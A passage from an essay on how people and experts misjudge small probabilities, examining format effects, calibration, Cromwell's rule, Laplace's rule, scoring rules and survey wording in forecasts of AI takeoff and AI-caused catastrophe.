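In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people misjudged exponential change considerably less when the series decreased, and about a quarter of those who saw numbers rather than graphs gave answers that fitted the correct rule. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines precisely but underestimated exponential growth. In an experiment for *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants likewise expected retirement savings to grow in a straight line for 40 years.

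This habit can lead forecasters to near-zero probabilities even if they have no view about jumps. Suppose AI's time horizon rises from 3 hours to 30 in a year. If it grows tenfold again, it will reach 300 hours the next year. Someone who instead adds another 27 hours each year would expect to reach 300 hours in ten years, and would think it almost impossible by next year.

I doubt that this explains much of what professional forecasters say about AI, because they rarely extrapolate by eye. They use doubling times or logarithmic graphs, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line. The LEAP experts' forecast of the time horizon matched a seven-month doubling time almost exactly. But if the doubling time shortens, the line curves upward, and people who are good at extending straight lines may miss that curve, though these experiments did not test whether they do.

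Most real exponential growth, such as the spread of an epidemic, eventually runs into limits, as Schonger and Sele (2021) point out in *Intuition and exponential growth*. People who underestimate growth can therefore, by accident, make better long-run forecasts.

### Events that do not get their own box

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) asked people why a car might fail to start. One group divided the probability among seven causes, including "all other problems". Another group got a list with three of the causes removed, so those three now belonged under "all other problems".

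| Cause | Full list | Shortened list |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% |
| Starting system | 20% | not listed |
| Ignition system | 14% | not listed |
| Vandalism | 5% | not listed |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

On the shortened list, "all other problems" should have received 47%, the sum of the last four figures for the full list, but it received 14%. Experienced car mechanics made the same kind of error, though they knew that cars have ignition systems.

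In Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994), people assign probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description has some support, s, which depends on the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). Splitting A into named parts reminds people of more evidence, so the parts together have at least as much support as A alone. When Tversky and Koehler asked students what share of deaths have natural causes, the average answer was 58%. Separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

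The higher total for natural causes was closer to the truth, since they account for more than nine in ten American deaths. But splitting up unnatural causes also raised their total, from 32% to 53%, which was further from the truth. Listing the parts of an event raises the probability people assign to it, whether or not their original estimate was too low.

Listing an outcome as a separate option can also raise the probability people give it. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found in five studies that people start from an equal share for each option and then adjust too little, a bias they call partition dependence. Suppose a forecaster believes an acceleration has a 1% chance but gives the equal split a weight of 10%. With five options, the equal share is 20% and the forecaster reports 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. With only "yes" and "no", the equal share is 50% and the forecaster reports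 5.9%. The bias was smaller for people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

A forecaster who lists the ways AI could develop and ends with "something else" will probably give too little probability to that last entry, which could include an insight nobody has had yet. A direct yes-or-no question about a takeoff names the event, which tends to make forecasters give it too much. METR's four extreme events were named in this way, and the superforecasters still gave medians below 0.5%, so neglect of a "something else" category can't be why those answers were low.

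### The percent and 1-in-X test

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it changed how it asked about extinction. Alongside its 2022 tournament, it surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fall between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates.

The institute then asked members of the same group again, but first showed them ten events with known probabilities. These included a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People answered by filling in X in "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

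*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* puts this drop at 750,000-fold for extinction from any cause and 600,000-fold for extinction from AI. Nothing had happened in the world to justify such a change.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the result in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the institute removed the lowest examples and asked again, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have been badly miscalibrated, or they may have meant "very unlikely" and picked the number that seemed closest to that. Percentages can mislead in the same way. Karger recalls that when a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, about the chance of AI causing human extinction, she said she was an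 optimist and then put it at maybe 15%.

The test changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested separating them by giving very rare examples as percentages to one group and fairly common ones as "1 in X" to another. Some people may also have misunderstood the "1 in X" format. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), readers sometimes take 1 in 700 to be a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number.

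The lower answer, 1 in 30 million, is not correct either. It would make AI less likely to wipe out humanity by 2100 than a given newborn is to become president, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could make anyone that sure. Examples can also push an answer up. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American has less than a 1 in a million chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez raised this to 1 in 70,000, close to Karger's figure of about 1 in 50,000.

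#### What the test means for near-zero forecasts

The near-zero AI forecasts that people quote, such as the skeptics' 0.12% for an existential catastrophe, are usually percentages. The test suggests that the exact size of such a number depends partly on how the question is asked. A person who answers 0.1% thinks the event is very unlikely, but may not think it is ten times less likely than an event they would put at 1%. A cost-benefit analysis that multiplies the 0.1% by the number of lives at stake may therefore treat the answer as more precise than it is.

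The answer format seems to affect the ratio between two risk estimates less than the estimates themselves. The public's median estimate of extinction risk from AI was 40% of its median for extinction from all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in "1 in X", even though the estimates themselves differed enormously between formats.

Asking the public for answers as "1 in X", with examples, instead of percentages made their answers far lower. This complicates the view that near-zero forecasts are too low, because forecasts given as percentages may already be higher than they would be in the other format. The result also doesn't directly apply to METR's figures of 8% and 20% for an acceleration. Replying to the critic, one of the institute's researchers called the effect a measurement problem in low-probability forecasting, distinct from the general effect of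 wording.

### Whether trained forecasters do better

As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the test with superforecasters or domain experts. An employee, commenting under the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the format lowered superforecasters' answers only a thousandfold, their 0.38% for extinction caused by AI would become about 1 in 260,000.

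Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly in tournaments that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015. According to *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts in these tournaments. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed three years of this data and found that forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. They were overconfident by about 3 percentage points, especially in their most confident forecasts, and training reduced the error.

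An error of three percentage points hardly matters for a forecast of 50%, but it matters a lot for one near zero. If events that forecasters put at 1% happened 4% of the time, they would happen four times as often as forecast. The three-point figure is an average over all levels of confidence, so the error at 1% could be larger or smaller.

Other research suggests that people's low probabilities are too high. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites studies in which people overestimated the probability of rare events and avoided answers close to 0% or 100%. This is partly because probabilities can't go below 0%. Someone who should say 1% can answer 5 points too high but at most 1 point too low, so random errors raise the average. These studies are about people in general, and training may remove some of the error.

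The million forecasts covered only hundreds of events, and forecasts about the same event succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than a million independent forecasts would. Many very low forecasts are also easy. If a leader looks secure the day before a deadline, anyone can safely give a 1% chance that the leader will lose office by then. Good calibration on such questions is weak evidence about the accuracy of a 1% forecast for the next decade. Karger says most of the evidence on forecasting methods comes from questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%.

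The usual calibration chart can hide a large error. Suppose it groups all forecasts from 0% to 5%, and half of these are 0.1% and half are 4%. If the events given 0.1% happen 1% of the time, and those given 4% happen 3.1% of the time, the group's average forecast and average outcome are both 2.05%. The chart then shows perfect calibration for the group, even though the 0.1% forecasts are ten times too low.

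Trained people make finer distinctions between probabilities than ordinary language allows. When researchers rounded 764,448 geopolitical forecasts to the precision of phrases such as "unlikely", the forecasts became less accurate, and those of skilled forecasters tended to lose the most accuracy. But the result doesn't depend on extreme probabilities, so it doesn't show that anyone can tell 0.1% from 0.01%.

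Skilled forecasters can also be hard to identify. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, surveyed 1,147 people recruited online, who forecast quantities such as an exchange rate. When people assigned probabilities to fixed ranges, their accuracy in an early survey correlated with their accuracy in a later one at only 0.26. When they instead gave the values they thought had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not being exceeded, the correlation was 0.58. A ranking of forecasters may therefore depend a good deal on luck and on the format of the forecasts, although a record over hundreds of questions is much more reliable than one survey.

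In the institute's own tournament, superforecasters and experts were much more accurate than educated members of the public on the 38 resolved questions, according to *Assessing near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But some participants gave forecasts of zero that are hard to defend. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) found that 7 of 163 forecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, and 10 of 161 did so for nuclear war. Some of them may have rounded down a tiny number, but the data don't show how tiny.

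### From gambles to a takeoff

None of these experiments put people in the position of an AI forecaster, who judges an unprecedented technology with real stakes. The gambles had known odds and small payoffs. The extinction survey asked about something unprecedented, but nobody can check the answers or pay people for accurate ones before 2100. A forecaster with a reputation to protect might think harder than a student in an experiment, or might just stay close to what colleagues say.

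The sizes of these effects therefore can't serve as corrections. It would be a mistake to multiply a superforecaster's 0.1% by some factor because students neglected a 10% loss, or to divide it by 750,000 because the public changed its estimate of extinction risk. The directions of the effects are more useful, but they depend on whether the forecaster was already thinking about the event and on how the question described it.

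Karger hopes to get closer to the real problem in steps. Researchers can already test different ways of asking about the chance of dying from lightning this year, because they know the answer. If they ask about the same chance in 50 years, technology adds uncertainty, but the base rate is still somewhat relevant. An early experiment with a few hundred people, led by Pavel Atanasov, suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate estimates of low probabilities than others, though Karger wasn't sure the result would hold up.

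## Why a probability of zero is a mistake, and how far above zero to go

A forecaster who starts with a probability of zero and follows the rules of probability will stay at zero, whatever happens. Arithmetic is enough to show this problem, but experiments don't show how much a forecaster should raise a small probability.

The rule for learning from evidence is Bayes' rule, which is simplest with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

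odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose METR publishes a finding that is 20 times as likely if AI research is about to speed up threefold as it is otherwise. If a forecaster's prior (the probability before seeing the finding) was 5%, the finding raises the odds from 1:19 to 20:19, which is a probability of 51%. A prior of 0.1% rises to about 2%, but a prior of zero stays at zero because 20 times zero is zero. The table adds a second and a third finding of the same strength.

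| Prior | After one finding | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 29% | 89% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| 5% | 51% | 95% | 99.8% |

The forecaster who started at 0.1% changes slowly at first but has nearly caught up by the third finding. The table assumes that the findings are independent. Surprises about AI often aren't, so three of them usually justify a smaller update than the table shows.

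The statistician Dennis Lindley called the advice to avoid probabilities of zero "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* gives the rule as never assigning 0 to an event unless logic shows it to be false, or 1 unless logic shows it to be true. Lindley would even leave a one-in-a-million chance that the moon is made of green cheese, because someone who started at zero could not change their mind even if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

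Few people who answer zero would keep that answer whatever the evidence. The seven tournament participants who put AI-caused extinction at exactly zero would presumably have reconsidered if an AI system had started killing people, so they probably meant that the probability was too small to bother estimating. But people who use those forecasts can't tell how small, and a single zero can make the results of some methods of combining forecasts useless.

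### Does every possibility deserve some probability?

Philosophers use the name "regularity" for the principle that anything possible should get a probability above zero. One argument for it is that a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, as the table shows. David Lewis thought this stubbornness unreasonable in anyone who learns from experience. A second argument is that if you give an event zero probability, you should be willing to give away a bet that pays its holder £1 if the event happens. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) explains that you can't gain from this and might lose £1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* traces this argument to John Kemeny and Abner Shimony in 1955. It adds that the usual arguments of this type show a guaranteed loss, whereas this one shows only a possible loss, so it is debatable how bad the mistake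 is.

The main objection to never assigning zero comes from cases with infinitely many possible outcomes. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek imagines throwing a dart at random at the line from 0 to 1. If every point has the same positive probability, even one in a billion, the probabilities of a billion and one points add up to more than 1. So each point has to get zero, yet the dart will land on one of them. Lewis's answer was to use infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Hájek replies with a proof by the philosopher Alexander Pruss that some possibilities must still get zero if the possibilities form a larger infinity than the available probability values.

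The stubbornness argument also has a gap. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) argues that it depends on a definition of conditional probability that is undefined when the evidence had zero probability. Other definitions don't have this problem, and under one of them, someone who gave zero probability to the dart landing exactly on ½ can become certain of it after learning that it did.

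None of this justifies giving a takeoff a probability of zero. Forecasters choose among a few possible answers or predict whether a number, such as a benchmark score, will fall in some range, not whether it will equal one value to infinitely many decimal places. Even Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, says that the infinite cases philosophers discuss most don't come up in scientific practice.

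Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, raises an objection that matters more for forecasters. People can't list every coherent possibility, let alone update a probability for each one. Greco suggests that they first build a small model of the situation and then calculate inside it, and that open-mindedness applies mostly to the first step. Possibilities outside the model get no probability at all. Japan's earthquake forecasters went wrong at the first step, so changing every zero inside their model to a small positive number would not have helped.

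Regularity also doesn't specify how far above zero to go. Someone who gives a takeoff a probability of 1 in 10^100 obeys Cromwell's rule, but would need 77 independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 20 to reach even odds. You can reverse this calculation to check a forecast. If two such findings would bring you to even odds, your prior was about 1 in 400, so a forecast of 1 in a million doesn't match what you believe.

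### Estimates for events that have never happened

The oldest tool for choosing a probability above zero is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century. If an event has happened in s of n trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). It initially assumes that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. A variant based on the work of Harold Jeffreys adds half of each, which gives (s + ½)/(n + 1).

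AI Impacts' two AI trends covered 36 years between them without a jump of more than ten years' progress. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 38 chance (2.6%) of a jump in the next year, and Jeffreys' variant gives 1.4%. Over the next ten years, the chances are 21% and 11%. These estimates look much too high, because large jumps occurred at about 0.1% a year across AI Impacts' whole collection. That rate excludes smaller jumps, but most of the clear jumps in the collection were large, so the exclusion explains little of the gap. With only 36 years of data, the imaginary success that the rule adds has too much influence on the answer.

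The result can also depend on how you count trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has gone a decade without an earthquake. If the decade is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If each year is a trial, the chance is 48%, and it approaches 50% as the trials get shorter. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit. After T years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next t years is t/(T + t). They warn that this estimate is too high when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

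With their formula, you don't have to choose between years and months, but you still have to decide whether to count calendar time at all. Suppose the computing power behind the best AI systems doubled 20 times during those 36 years and will double another 20 times in the next ten. If each doubling is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 49% chance of a jump in the next ten years, compared with 21% if each year is a trial.

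Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* shows how badly Laplace's rule can fail for ambitious research. Applied to AGI in 1956, when the field began, the rule would have given a 91% chance of success within ten years. Davidson instead bases the starting probability on similar projects. If the probability is 1 in N for the first year, it falls to 1 in (N + n) after n years without success. For AGI, Davidson preferred a starting probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

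As an illustration, applying that range to a jump in AI gives a 1% to 7% chance of one in the ten years after 36 years without one. Almost all of that spread comes from the starting probability. A forecaster who began at 1 in 1,000 a year has moved only to 1 in 1,036. A few decades without a jump are therefore weak evidence for a near-zero probability, as Davidson also found for AGI. Anyone who gives such a forecast needs another reason for it, such as the history of other technologies or a physical limit.

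All these methods only work if you can name the event. For events nobody has thought of, statisticians have the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. To estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a kind you haven't seen, you divide the number of kinds you have seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies and 12 species appear only once among them, the next butterfly has about a 12% chance of belonging to a new species.

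AI Impacts' ten largest jumps make a rough example. Two came from transatlantic telegraph cables, and you could count each of the other eight as a kind of its own. That gives an estimated 80% chance (8/10) that the next large jump will come from a kind of technology not on the list. If you group the pyramid with the bridge as structures, and the Paris Gun, nuclear weapons and the missile as weapons, only three kinds appear once and the estimate falls to 30%. Ten hand-picked events are too few for either number to be reliable, and the estimate doesn't predict when the next jump will come. But people in the car-repair experiment left almost nothing for "something else", and the estimate gives forecasters a reason to leave more.

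### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

A forecaster can also ask how likely their own argument is to be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts a disaster at one in a billion, that is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

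Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.01%. You think there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, and a 5% chance of the event if it is. The overall probability of the event is then 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.5%. This is 50 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. With the same doubts about the model, the overall probability cannot fall below 0.5%, even if the model gives zero. The correction matters much less for ordinary probabilities. If the model had given 10%, the same doubts would have lowered it slightly, to 9.5%.

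Serious arguments fail fairly often. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Another study they cite found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were slips in rounding or copying. Experts can also miss something important when the stakes are high. In 1954, an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out how one form of lithium would react. Models of how AI will develop have been tested far less than nuclear physics had been by then, so a 10% chance of a serious flaw seems modest.

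The extreme version of this problem arose over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying it. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* discusses commenters who used this to calculate probabilities of disaster as low as 1 in 10^25. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 1 in 10^40. The argument may well support such numbers if every step is right, but the chance that physicists have misunderstood something about cosmic rays is far greater than 1 in 10^25.

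The safety case for an earlier accelerator used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found that it did have a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence of safety than it is, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. They corrected the argument and concluded that the risk was even lower, under 1 in a trillion per year.

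So a flaw in the argument against an event doesn't necessarily make the event likely. The event's probability if the argument is flawed is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and the floor depends directly on it. If the event in the example has a 0.5% chance when the model is wrong, rather than 5%, the total falls from 0.5% to 0.06%. A second argument can also lower the floor. If another model reaches the same conclusion, also has a 10% chance of being wrong, and fails independently of the first, both are wrong only 1% of the time. Two forecasters who both assume that the world changes slowly aren't independent in this way.

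A careful superforecaster may already have allowed for being wrong, so you can't simply add this floor to their number. But you can work out how much doubt the number leaves room for. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and the concerned group gave 20%. A skeptic who thought there was a 10% chance that the concerned group's figure was right would have to say at least 2%. To stay at 0.12%, the skeptic can give that possibility at most a 0.6% chance. A skeptic could fairly give a group recruited for its worries less weight than typical experts, but 0.6% is still a very confident dismissal. By contrast, someone at 20% who gives the skeptics' figure a 10% chance of being right moves only to about 18%.

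### How scoring rules treat near-zero forecasts

Forecasters could in principle learn from scoring rules to avoid overconfident low probabilities, but the most popular rule, the Brier score, barely penalizes such forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores as defined here. Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

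| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.903 | 0.0025 | 3.0 | 0.05 |

If the true chance is 5%, forecasting 0.1% instead of 5% raises the expected loss by 0.002 under the Brier score and 0.15 under the logarithmic score. Because the two scores use different scales, it is fairer to compare each increase with the expected loss from forecasting 5%, which is the lowest possible. The error raises that loss by about 5% under the Brier score and about 74% under the logarithmic score.

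*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) explains how the Brier and logarithmic scores differ. The Brier score penalizes an error of a given number of percentage points equally at any probability, so forecasting 0.1% when the true probability is 5% adds the same average penalty as forecasting 54.9% when it is 50%. The logarithmic score penalizes errors near 0 and 1 much more heavily, and the first of these errors adds about 30 times the penalty of the second.

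The Brier score can even rate a forecast of zero above a sensible guess. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives the example of an event with a 10% chance, for which a forecast of 0% scores better on average than a forecast of 25%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) finds that the Brier score gives a better score to earthquake probabilities that are a thousand times too low than to ones that are four times too high. The logarithmic score reverses this order for rare events.

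Jewson's proposal to abandon the Brier score goes too far. The score doesn't reward anyone for saying 0% when they believe 10%, and the difference between 0.1% and 5% is unimportant for many everyday decisions, though it matters a lot for a catastrophe. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones. The tournaments in which superforecasters became known used the Brier score, so a good record there is weak evidence that someone can make that distinction.

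The logarithmic score has its own drawback, since a single forecast of zero for an event that happens gives an infinitely bad score. One badly worded question could then outweigh years of good forecasts. MacKay describes a score designed for rare events such as earthquakes. A forecaster who gives a probability q scores 1 − q, plus the logarithm of q, which is negative, if an earthquake happens. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the score by about 0.1 if there is no earthquake. If there is one, the logarithmic penalty falls from 13.8 to 2.3. Forecasts of zero still have to be forbidden under this score.

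Prizes can undo the benefits of any of these scores. MacKay warns that forecasters who compete for first place do better by exaggerating than by being honest. Suppose 50 people forecast 20 independent events that each have a 5% chance of happening. 49 of them honestly answer 5%, and the other answers zero every time. The person who answered zero wins if none of the events happens, which has a 36% chance, under either the Brier or the logarithmic score. In an equal contest, each person would have a 1 in 50 chance of winning, which is 18 times lower.

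### Problems with a fixed floor

Forecasters can't apply a fixed minimum probability, such as 1%, to every scenario. If someone writes 300 stories about how AI might develop, only one of which can come true, giving each at least 1% brings the total to at least 300%, when it can't exceed 100%.

People could also exploit the floor by splitting up an event. A takeoff could begin in any of the 120 months of the next decade, so a 1% floor for each month would put the probability of a takeoff within ten years at 120% or more. You can avoid this by setting a 1% floor for the whole decade and dividing it among the months, which gives each month less than 0.01%. But someone still has to decide which events belong together, and people who list the possibilities differently will get different answers.

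A floor on tiny probabilities has another problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to kill a billion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet. If you must give every threat at least a one-in-a-million chance, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000 lives, and you should pay. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that worrying about AI doesn't make the same mistake, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. This does little to persuade skeptics, who dispute those probabilities, but even their estimate of 0.12% is more than a thousand times the mugger's one in a million.

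Ord and colleagues answer this better, using the example of someone who worries that dropping a pencil could destroy the world. There is no plausible way for this to happen, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two worries cancel out. The feedback argument for an acceleration does describe a plausible mechanism, and METR has found some evidence of it at Anthropic, so an acceleration deserves more than the token probability you might give to the pencil disaster.

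Some near-zero probabilities are well founded even after you allow for mistakes, because the event would be improbable even if your model were wrong. If a lottery has sold 10 million tickets, yours has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning. There may be a 1% chance that someone has rigged the draw, but you have no reason to think they rigged it for you, so your chance is still about 1 in 10 million.

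METR's experts thought a threefold acceleration of AI research was more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. A forecaster who accepts this, and gives even a 5% chance that a panel will agree early enough before 2029, can't consistently give the acceleration a probability below 2.5%. A forecaster who expects a shortage of computing power to prevent the acceleration could consistently give a lower probability.

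## How to ask forecasters about takeoff speed

In 2023 AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely machines were to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 20 years. The median answer was 30%. When it asked other researchers the same question about every occupation, the median was 2%. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two questions describe almost the same event.

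AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half of the researchers gave a probability for a fixed number of years, and the other half gave the number of years until the probability reached a fixed level. The table shows the median answers, from Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024).

| Answer | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
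| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |

Researchers who named a year expected AI sooner than those who named a probability. The first group's median estimate was a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 20 years, while the second group gave that only a 30% chance. Nobody knows which form of the question gets more accurate answers, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

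The 0% in the table means that at least half of the researchers who answered that question wrote exactly zero. They were judging when human-level AI will arrive, not how fast it will improve afterwards, but their answers show how easily a change of wording can produce a near-zero forecast. The word "occupation" may not be the only cause, because these researchers had just considered several specific jobs, including surgeon, and only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

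Asking for a year also biases answers, because it implies that the event will happen eventually. Forecasters who doubt this have to give a very distant date. Some researchers evidently did, since the mean number of years until a 10% chance of automating every occupation was about 500,000, while the median was 40. A survey on takeoff speed should therefore ask both for the year at a given probability and for the probability by a given year, accept "never" as an answer, and show forecasters where their two answers conflict.

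### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, had a different wording problem in 2025. Its organizers described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. For rapid progress, the average expert answered 23%. The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported this expected share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

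But a share of votes is not a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* points out that if you expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote, you may think the candidate is almost certain to win. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal worked out how much the two kinds of answer can differ.

The difference is especially large for near-zero forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 0.5% chance, and expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people read the scenarios differently. The institute scored answers by their squared error, so the forecaster's best answer is the expected share, 0.005 × 80% + 0.995 × 10%, or about 10%. Someone who gives rapid progress a 5% chance should answer 13.5%, so nobody could tell from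 the two answers that these people's beliefs differ tenfold.

Many panelists probably did no such calculation and gave their own probability instead. One superforecaster on the panel said so publicly. The 23% therefore combines answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. It also defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that a vote gives the institute something to score. Ezra Karger, the research director, added that even a panelist who will choose "rapid" whatever happens can usefully predict how the others will vote. He also objected that the report's main findings rested on plenty of other evidence, and titotal accepted this. Titotal suggested asking for a plain probability as well as something the institute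 can score. This seems right, since most readers want to know the plain probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a better form of question in 2026, when it asked for the probability that most panelists would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. Answers to this question can be scored, but the form still isn't ideal for very unlikely events. If you think the panel has a 2% chance of wrongly voting yes, you can't answer much below 2%, however improbable you think the event is.

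*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used similar scenarios but asked for the probability that an expert panel would choose each one. Economists gave rapid progress 14% on average, and superforecasters gave it 12.6%. These numbers are lower than LEAP's, as you would expect if the question about shares had inflated LEAP's answers. But different people answered the two surveys, several months apart, so the comparison isn't a real test of the wording.

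Critics also objected to the scenarios. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. *A major flaw* calls this nearly AGI and objects that panelists had no scenario in which progress stalled. Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panelists were choosing the "best match", so the slow scenario also covers anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

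That second reply rather strengthens the criticism. If people disagree this much about what AI can already do, "slow progress" could mean no progress to one panelist and a lot to another. People also tend to spread their probability evenly over the options they see, so a list that starts with an ambitious scenario can pull the forecast upward. A fair list should describe fast, steady and slow outcomes at the same length, and the slow end should include no progress.

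### Asking about a rate

Forecasters can avoid many of these arguments by predicting a measured rate instead of choosing a story. METR's question about a threefold acceleration is the best existing example. But no instrument measures effective compute, and METR saw signs in participants' written reasons that some had understood the question differently.

A published index of AI scores is easier to check, but the question has to specify how it will be settled if the index stops being usable. That is quite likely in a fast takeoff, because AI would soon score near the maximum on the tests. LEAP's question about the FrontierMath benchmark has such a rule. If Epoch AI stops publishing credible results, or scores above 90% make further testing pointless, the Forecasting Research Institute will settle the question with at least three outside experts.

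Forecasters should also give a whole range of rates. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes giving forecasters set probabilities, down to 0.1%, and having them choose the cut-off point for each. For AI, you would ask the forecaster to name a rate of progress that they think AI has only a 1% chance of exceeding. The resulting range covers slow, steady and fast progress without singling out one dramatic event. But people who start from a central guess often give ranges that are too narrow, as the finance chiefs did, so it is worth also asking directly about the threefold acceleration.

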